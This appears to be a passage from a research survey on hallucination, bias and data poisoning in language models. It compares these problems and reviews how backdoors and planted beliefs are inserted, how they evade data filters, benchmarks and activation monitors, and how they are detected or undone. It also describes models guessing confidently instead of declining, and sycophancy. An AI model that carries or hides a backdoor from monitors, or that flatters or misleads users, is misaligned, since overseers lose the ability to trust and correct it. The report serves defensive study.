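Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a test counts only correct answers, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If each wrong answer costs a point, guessing earns

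0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4

and declining is better. In general, a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

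The trade-off persists in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### How often current models get facts wrong

Hallucination rates depend heavily on what a test counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%.

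Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, is 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. That leaves about 9% that it declined or answered only in part, which makes its hallucination rate

12 ÷ (12 + 9) ≈ 0.57, or 57%

When the most accurate model doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer instead of declining more than half the time. The rate for LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is only 8%. A model that knows little can do well on this measure by declining to answer.

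Questions about things that don't exist measure hallucination more cleanly, since nobody could have planted the answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked to classify microbes with made-up names and could answer "NA" for any they did not recognise. The models invented a classification in 33.6% of responses. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for a small Llama model.

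Error rates in everyday use are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test used conversations in which people had already flagged a mistake. OpenAI warns that error rates in such conversations are much higher than in normal use.

The broadest figures on AI answers about news come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists checked answers from four AI assistants and found a significant problem in 45% of them, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and major accuracy errors 20%. The accuracy errors included outdated as well as invented information, so none of these figures is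 a hallucination rate. The assistants seemed to be improving. According to the EBU and BBC, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%.

### Where bias comes from

A biased answer may leave out one side's best argument or describe the two sides in different tones, even if every statement in it is true. Some of this bias comes from uneven sources, such as when one side of a dispute publishes more, a government removes its critics' writing, or a filter keeps more of one kind of page than another. The sample answers and rules that a developer chooses for post-training can also add a slant, as the refusals of Chinese models suggest.

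Human raters are another source of bias. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people preferred. The model can pick up any taste or political outlook that most of the raters share. Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* says that this kind of training leads to sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic model may lean left for one person and right for another, so it could appear neutral in a test that averages over many users.

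The most publicised recent measurement of political slant is Convovo's election test, described earlier, in which GPT-6.1 Sol picked mostly Democrats and Grok 4.7 picked mostly Republicans. OpenAI's main criticism was that the test required the models to choose.

Forcing a model to choose a candidate also hides how strong its preference is. A model that rated the Democrat at 52% in every race and always named the candidate it rated higher would pick the Democrat 100% of the time. The count is therefore good evidence of which way each model leans, but poor evidence of how strongly it leans.

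A more basic problem with measuring political bias is that there is often no agreed neutral answer to compare with. A tester can check a chatbot's answer about someone's birthday by looking it up, but there is no similar reference for the share of Democrats it should recommend.

### How the three differ

| | Poisoning | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone plants text in the training data | Gaps in knowledge, and tests that reward guessing | Uneven sources, post-training and raters' preferences |
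| Intent | Deliberate | None | Usually none, sometimes deliberate |
| Pattern of errors | A particular claim, preference or triggered behaviour | Scattered, with changing details | A lean in one direction across related questions |
| Do repeated answers agree? | Usually on the main claim | Often not | Usually in direction, but they may vary with the language or the user |
| Do different models share it? | If they trained on the same planted text | Less often, especially in exact details | Often, if they used similar sources |
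| Visible on standard benchmarks? | Rarely | Yes, on factual tests | Only on tests designed for it |
| Remedy | Remove the planted text and retrain | Let the model decline or look up the answer | Rebalance the sources or change post-training |

Most rows describe tendencies, and it is easy to read too much into the row on repeated answers. Pure guesses do tend to vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. If a model spread its guesses evenly over the year, any two would have only a 1 in 365 chance of matching. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's dissertation.

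But some wrong answers are stable. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked each model whether its two answers were consistent. They kept the first answer if the two were consistent and otherwise counted the model as declining to answer. The rate of wrong answers is the plain accuracy score minus the score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

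| Model | Correct, no filter | Correct, with filter | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

About a third as many wrong answers remained in three of the models, and two-thirds as many in Claude Opus 4.5. It is very unlikely that anyone planted many of these. Some may be mistakes copied from the web, and others may be guesses that a model makes every time.

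When a model makes the same error consistently, that is better evidence that the error has a source than that the source was malicious. Krestnikov found that training partly filtered out random errors but did not filter out most consistent ones. A further experiment, with models of up to 3.08 billion weights, used false answers whose form depended on the problem. The correct answer's share of the probability was about 5 percentage points above the level expected from frequency alone when the models could not learn which false answer went with which problem, and 7 points below it when they could. Planted claims and common misconceptions are both regular in this way, so either could survive training.

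Overall scores on standard benchmarks reveal little about poisoning, though scores by subject might help. Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on false material about the spleen, and its score on the MMLU test of academic knowledge fell by 8.0 points. Truthful material on the same subject caused almost as large a drop, so the falsehoods accounted for only about 0.2 points. Scores on individual subjects varied more with the training topic. The college medicine score fell by 9.2 points after training on the false spleen material and by 0.6 after training on false capitals, while the "global facts" score fell by 2.0 and 12.0 points, respectively. However, these subject figures compare each model with its original version, so they may reflect the topic of the extra training rather than its falsity.

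### One false figure about the bushfires

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that police arrested 183 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police actually reported taking legal action of various kinds against 183 people, and charging 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. An investigator could try these checks.

| Check | Result that would help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
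| Switch off search and ask again | The claim disappears, so it probably came from a fetched page | If it remains, the model may have learned it or guessed it |
| Ask many times in new conversations | The number keeps changing, which suggests invention | A stable number can still be a habitual guess |
| Ask with neutral and leading wording | The claim appears only when the user hints at it, which suggests sycophancy | A weakly learned claim may also need a hint |
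| Ask about fires in other years and countries | The model exaggerates arson there too, which suggests a slant | Planted text could also teach a general slant |
| Ask other developers' models | They give the same odd figure, so they probably share a source | The source may be an honest mistake |
| Find out who published the claim and when | Many new sites carried it at once, which suggests a campaign | Ordinary rumours also spread by copying |

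The number 183 matches the police total exactly, so the model almost certainly didn't produce it at random. But it may have drawn on only the accurate police statement and confused the total with the number of arson cases, as the people who wrote the Facebook posts may have done.

Repetition of the same number is weaker evidence of poisoning than it seems. In the experiments by Tian and Rizoiu, models whose extra training did not include the false posts still often gave the same figure, 133. These models all started from the same weights, so they may have shared a tendency to guess that number. An investigator who had only the repeated figure to go on might waste days searching for a website that contained it.

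Repeating the question also works less well when the chatbot searches the web. Alyukov and colleagues found that copies of ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok disagreed only 3–4% of the time about the Russian claims they tested, whereas an earlier study of other chatbots found disagreement of up to 53%. If every copy fetches the same bad page, the false answer will look as stable as one learned in training.

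The bushfire experiment allows a rough estimate of how much one answer should change an investigator's mind. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, and models trained on corrected posts did so in 3 of 36. The claim is therefore five times as likely from a model that learned the false version. Suppose the investigator began with a 5% suspicion that false posts had shaped the model, which is odds of 1 to 19. The answer raises the odds to 5 to 19, and the probability to

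5 ÷ (5 + 19) ≈ 0.21, or 21%

If the alternative is a model that read only unrelated text, which made the claim in 1 of 36 answers, the probability of poisoning is 44%. The 5% starting probability is invented and the rates come from small models, but the calculation shows why a single false answer, even a suspiciously specific one, usually shouldn't settle whether a model was poisoned.

Tracing the claim to the Facebook posts would not settle whether anyone poisoned the model either. People apparently wrote those posts to persuade other people, so a model that learned from them would have learned a falsehood without being poisoned. Only evidence that the writers meant to influence models, such as a contract that mentions chatbots, could show otherwise.

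### Which problem deserves more concern

One reason to worry more about hallucination and bias than about poisoning is that both are common and well documented. Independent testers measure wrong answers in each new generation of models, and researchers have found political slants in many of them. There are few if any confirmed cases of an outsider deliberately poisoning the weights of a deployed commercial model. Llama 3.1 could recite an article from RT, but RT wrote it for human readers. A page of tarpit nonsense reached the FineWeb training set, but nobody has shown that it changed a model. Gaperon's developers planted triggers in their own models, but the triggers were harmless and the developers disclosed them.

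False alarms also cause harm. Alyukov and colleagues warn that panic about disinformation can make people distrust accurate reporting and support repressive policies. Panic can also use up investigators' time, which a Russian campaign called Operation Overload has exploited by flooding analysts with requests to check false claims.

Successful poisoning would be hard to detect because the leading developers keep their training data secret, ordinary benchmarks miss narrow changes, and a planted claim looks like any other mistake. If a chatbot got 1% of a million factual answers wrong in a day, it would make 10,000 errors. A planted claim that appeared in 100 of those wrong answers would account for only one error in a hundred, and most people who noticed it would assume that the chatbot had made it up. More than half of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccuracies,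 but they have no way of knowing the cause, so surveys can't show whether poisoning is responsible.

The lack of confirmed poisoning cases is much weaker evidence against backdoors than against propaganda. A backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses its trigger, so the lack of confirmed cases is little evidence that none exist. A claim meant to change public opinion has to appear in answers to ordinary people, where journalists and rival campaigns can find it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence that nobody has yet changed leading models' answers on a closely watched subject by poisoning their weights. It is weaker evidence about obscure subjects, where few people ask questions and a planted falsehood would probably pass for a hallucination.

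## Preventing, detecting and undoing poisoning

A developer, unlike an outside investigator, can search the training text, examine the weights and control which pages a chatbot retrieves. It can remove poison before training, test the finished model, try to repair it and screen its answers. Most of these defences work much better against crude poisoning than subtle poisoning, and almost all work better if the developer already knows what to look for.

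### Securing and sorting the data

In May 2025 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published guidance on AI data security with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance covers the lapsed domains and badly timed Wikipedia snapshots described earlier and recommends cryptographic hashes as a defence, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*. GovCIO's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development* reports that the US Air Force is applying a similar idea by building a protected "golden record" of its training data.

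A matching hash does not show that the trusted copy was clean, and a mismatch is often harmless, as Carlini and colleagues found with images. According to CPO Magazine, thorough screening is practical for small, single-purpose systems, but not for language models that need text from the whole web.

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers process web pages. Software could separate comments from the main text, then delete them or filter them more strictly. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag new comments as riskier. Websites could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments.

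Nobody has measured how well these changes would work. Deleting comments would stop the attack that Graf and colleagues studied if the software recognised the comments, but it would also remove useful discussions and corrections. Comparing snapshots would also flag every honest new comment. Developers would have to do this before removing duplicates, because Olmo 3's process keeps only the latest of several near-identical pages.

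Blocking whole websites is simpler, and DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl for propaganda before training. The developer decides what counts as propaganda, often by relying on someone else's ratings. Those ratings can change, as when Voice of America was reclassified from independent to government-controlled in the database that Li and colleagues used. Blocking can also be used for censorship, because a blocklist works the same way whether it contains Russian propaganda sites or sites critical of a government. A Chinese regulator praised a developer for dropping "questionable" sources.

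Strict blocking would remove a lot of text in some languages. Li and colleagues' figures imply that blocking government-controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of Uyghur web pages. A model trained without propaganda might also be worse at recognising it. Filters that look for false claims, rather than blocking whole websites, could remove fact-checks that quote those claims. Giving doubtful sources less weight avoids some of these losses but leaves some planted text in the training data.

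### Poison that filters miss

Filters can catch planted text that looks unusual. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a known backdoor dataset and on poison designed to look harmless. One filter looked for unusually common words, and the other used an AI model to judge each sample. To create the harmless-looking poison, the researchers had a model with a hidden bias in favour of a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target.

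| Filter | Obvious backdoor caught | False alarms in that test | Subtle poison caught | Clean comparison data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | 100% | 0% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| AI judge | 100% | 6.0% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

The filters flagged the subtle poison about as often as clean data, or less often. Telling the AI judge the target and exactly how the poison was made raised its detection rate to only 1.4–5.8%.

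Models trained on the filtered data still adopted the preference. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers about its favourites after the researchers removed a random tenth of the poisoned data, and in 64% after they filtered it with the fully informed judge. The rate was 60% when another model paraphrased every answer in the training data. Draganov and colleagues call such reductions marginal, but paraphrasing cut the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini's rate from 78% to 24%. When the target was the United Kingdom, however, paraphrasing raised that model's rate from 36% to 52%.

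This attack would be hard to carry out from a web page. Most of the tests used only poisoned data for fine-tuning, and success depended on the share of poisoned samples, not their number. The result matters most to developers who buy post-training data or generate it with someone else's model.

A model can recognise planted text and still learn its claims in training. In *Believe It or Not*, the original Llama model rated many of the planted documents as highly likely to be machine-written, yet it absorbed their claims when trained on them. A developer could use such ratings to filter training data, but the filter would also remove legitimate machine-written text.

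### Why ordinary tests miss poisoning

A standard benchmark averages scores over many questions, and probably none of them contains the trigger. The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but a poisoned one agrees with the wrong answer if the prompt starts with a certain short phrase. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88%, so an ordinary test would not reveal the poisoning.

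Planted facts can escape notice because they affect few questions. The MMLU test has 14,042 questions, and one extra wrong answer would lower a model's score by 0.007 percentage points.

Comparing a model with a clean version of it can reveal more. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions' accuracy, but scores on one test, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10%. TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common human misconceptions. Scores fell in models with a backdoor that suppresses refusals and rose in models with a planted negative sentiment. Someone who downloads a finished model has no clean version to compare it with, and would not know whether to worry about a higher or a lower score.

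### Searching for hidden triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It uses three common features of backdoored models:

- Given only the formatting markers of a chat, they tend to reproduce pieces of their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable.
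- Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, extracts suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It requires no further training, which reduces the computation needed.

The scanner identified 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models probably have.

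Triggers based on meaning may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would reveal a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to it, and that sample would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only the idea that a model will reveal a trigger it has memorised, not Microsoft's whole scanner.

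Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into roughly 150 prompts, and did the same with the real trigger. The real trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 cases and was among the top three in 17. But because the researchers had put it on the list, the test shows whether a defender would recognise the trigger, not whether they would think to try it. Checking single tokens takes about

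24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million prompts

whereas checking every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion. Methods that use gradients to search more efficiently never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without any backdoor.

Jailbreaks also caused false alarms in the direct search. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the same misbehaviour as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could rule out most of these false alarms by measuring how each token changed the link between the model's weights and its behaviour. Imprecise triggers also make backdoors easier to find. A backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so an auditor could have found it without guessing that the trigger was Biden.

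### Monitoring the model's internal signals

A monitor can check a model's internal signals during use and raise an alarm when those signals look abnormal. Researchers often score such monitors by AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers have scored above 0.99 on laboratory models with known backdoors, but a backdoor designed to evade the classifier might not leave the same signs.

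Even an excellent monitor can produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, and one prompt in a million contains a trigger. In a million prompts, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and, at best, one correct alarm.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a model trained to hide its backdoor from monitors that look for unusual signals. The paper's own method instead estimates how training examples influence the model, and it detected the backdoor perfectly. On a simple, well-learned trigger, all the methods scored above 0.94.

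Hiding a backdoor can also weaken it. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to keep their internal signals normal on clean prompts, backdoors meant to stop the models refusing requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% in ordinary poisoned models. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers still worked about 68% of the time. That figure excludes the largest models, because the training had damaged their general ability.

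Detecting a trigger inside a model does not necessarily make it possible to turn the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features had little effect on the behaviour. Suppressing other features did weaken the response to the trigger. The researchers already knew the triggers, which made the search much easier.

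Planted beliefs have no trigger to detect, so checking for them requires a different test. Churina and colleagues measured whether each layer of a model favoured the true or the false answer. When at least half of the extra training text was false, the model switched to favouring the false answer mainly in its last layers. Copying internal signals from a clean model restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This helps locate the problem, but a developer needs a clean model and a list of facts to check. In the tests described earlier, a classifier designed to detect signs of falsehood could also miss plausible planted claims.

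Auditors can also question a model. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things and had an AI judge decide whether the answers seemed suspicious. The judge flagged every evaluation of a model poisoned to favour Reagan, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

### Whether retraining is the only cure

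Some effects of poisoning can be undone without fully retraining the model, and retraining doesn't guarantee a fix. DFRLab therefore goes too far in saying that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

In the experiments described earlier, post-training removed most of a planted preference for a company from larger models, and training that targeted a language-switching backdoor nearly eliminated it. But backdoors that produced gibberish or harmful actions survived post-training on clean data. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) reports that neither later adjustments nor retrieval fixed the medical models that Alber and colleagues had poisoned.

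According to research cited in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), post-training largely preserves the places where a model stores facts but substantially changes the internal signals involved in refusing requests. This could help explain why safety training removed a backdoor against refusals, but not why the planted preference for Citroën faded.

Further training on text that leaves out the false claim may not help. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on models that had learned false capital cities, and answers starting with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements worked far better. Where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models favoured the real capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons.

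Yet these corrected models failed at decisions that depended on the same facts. In the card game described earlier, they picked the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models given the same correction reached 88.4%. The false capital accounted for only 25 of the poisoned models' 825 choices, so they had not gone back to it. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative, although they still stated the facts correctly when asked directly.

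The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, with accuracy in the game at 82.7% after correction. This version is closer to poisoning on the web, where an outsider can add text but usually can't delete anyone else's. Both results come from one small model with three runs each. They show that a model can answer correctly without being fully repaired, but they don't show that correction usually fails.

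Model editing changes the weights that seem to hold a particular fact, without retraining the model on the whole collection. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), it suppresses the targeted facts in the model's behaviour. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that editing can make a model forget better than methods designed for unlearning, but overall performance suffers. Editing is better suited to correcting a known false claim than to removing an unknown backdoor. As described earlier, it may also override a fact without erasing it.

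Unlearning tries to remove the influence of specific training examples from a finished model. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on poisoned image classifiers and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, even when the developer had identified the poisoned data. A cruder approach is to delete parts of the network. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another), the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU. Deleting 90% of a network sometimes strengthened backdoors that changed its tone.

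Full retraining works only if the developer first removes the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any planted examples left in the data can put the trigger back into the new model. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer found only 200, the remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough to implant a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Retraining does not always have to start from scratch. If the poison entered only in a late stage, a developer could return to a copy of the model saved before that stage and retrain from there. Olmo 3's midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as its pretraining, so repeating it would take far less compute. This approach would not work if the poison were mixed throughout the pretraining data.

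### Screening answers

Poisoning through retrieval is easier to undo, because a company can block the site the material comes from. DFRLab recommends this for the Pravda network. But the operators can move to new domains, and blocking one website does not block copies of its articles elsewhere.

A chatbot can also rank pages by reliability or show who published them. Ranking helps when a reliable page exists, but in a data void the chatbot may do best to say that there is no good source. A link alone gives readers little protection, as the Israeli-funded sites show. Naming the funder in the answer would help more. Reliability ratings, like blocklists, require someone to decide whether a government broadcaster counts as reliable.

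Checking the finished answer can catch a false claim whatever its source. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), the paper by Alber and colleagues, describes a program that compares a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. The paper also reports an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught (R) with the share of alarms that were correct (P):

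F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. The share of false alarms would be higher wherever harmful statements were rarer than in the test. NYU Langone says the program worked in near-real time. A developer could in principle check training documents in the same way, but the published figures are for checking models' answers. The approach also needs a trusted database, which exists for medicine but not for most political disputes.

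### Whether poisoning favours the defender

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The defender can use methods that did not exist when the attacker acted, and can test the model as often as it likes. The planted text also has to pass the data filters, and its effect has to survive post-training.

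A backdoor needs only a small number of documents, which weakens this argument. Olmo 3's final web mix contained 3.15 billion documents. If 250 of them were planted, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the mix would produce 31.5 million false alarms, or 126,000 for each planted document. Anthropic itself says that developers need defences that work at this scale against a small, constant number of poisoned samples. Moving second also helps less if the defender doesn't know what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, even an exact description of the attack was not enough to stop it, though that attack needed a large share of the data.

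As described earlier, secrecy about training data hinders both attackers and outside researchers. It also limits people who download an open-weight model, who can scan the weights but often cannot inspect the data. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that their main option with a flagged model is to discard it.

Major developers have said more about the threat than about how they protect their own training data. In its account of the 250-document experiment, Anthropic calls for better defences but does not describe any it uses for Claude. Microsoft says it offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its service for building AI applications. That scan looks for harmful code in a model's files, not for behaviour the model learned in training. For poisoned weights, Microsoft recommends its new scanner alongside secure development, testing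 and monitoring.

A large company that keeps good records, can afford repeated tests and can retrain probably has the advantage over attackers. It is much less clear whether small developers who take their data from public crawls do. Graf and colleagues expect developers of models in languages other than English to be especially exposed, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of what is online in those languages. Shared audits of Common Crawl could help these developers most, because one audit would benefit everyone who trains on the same pages.
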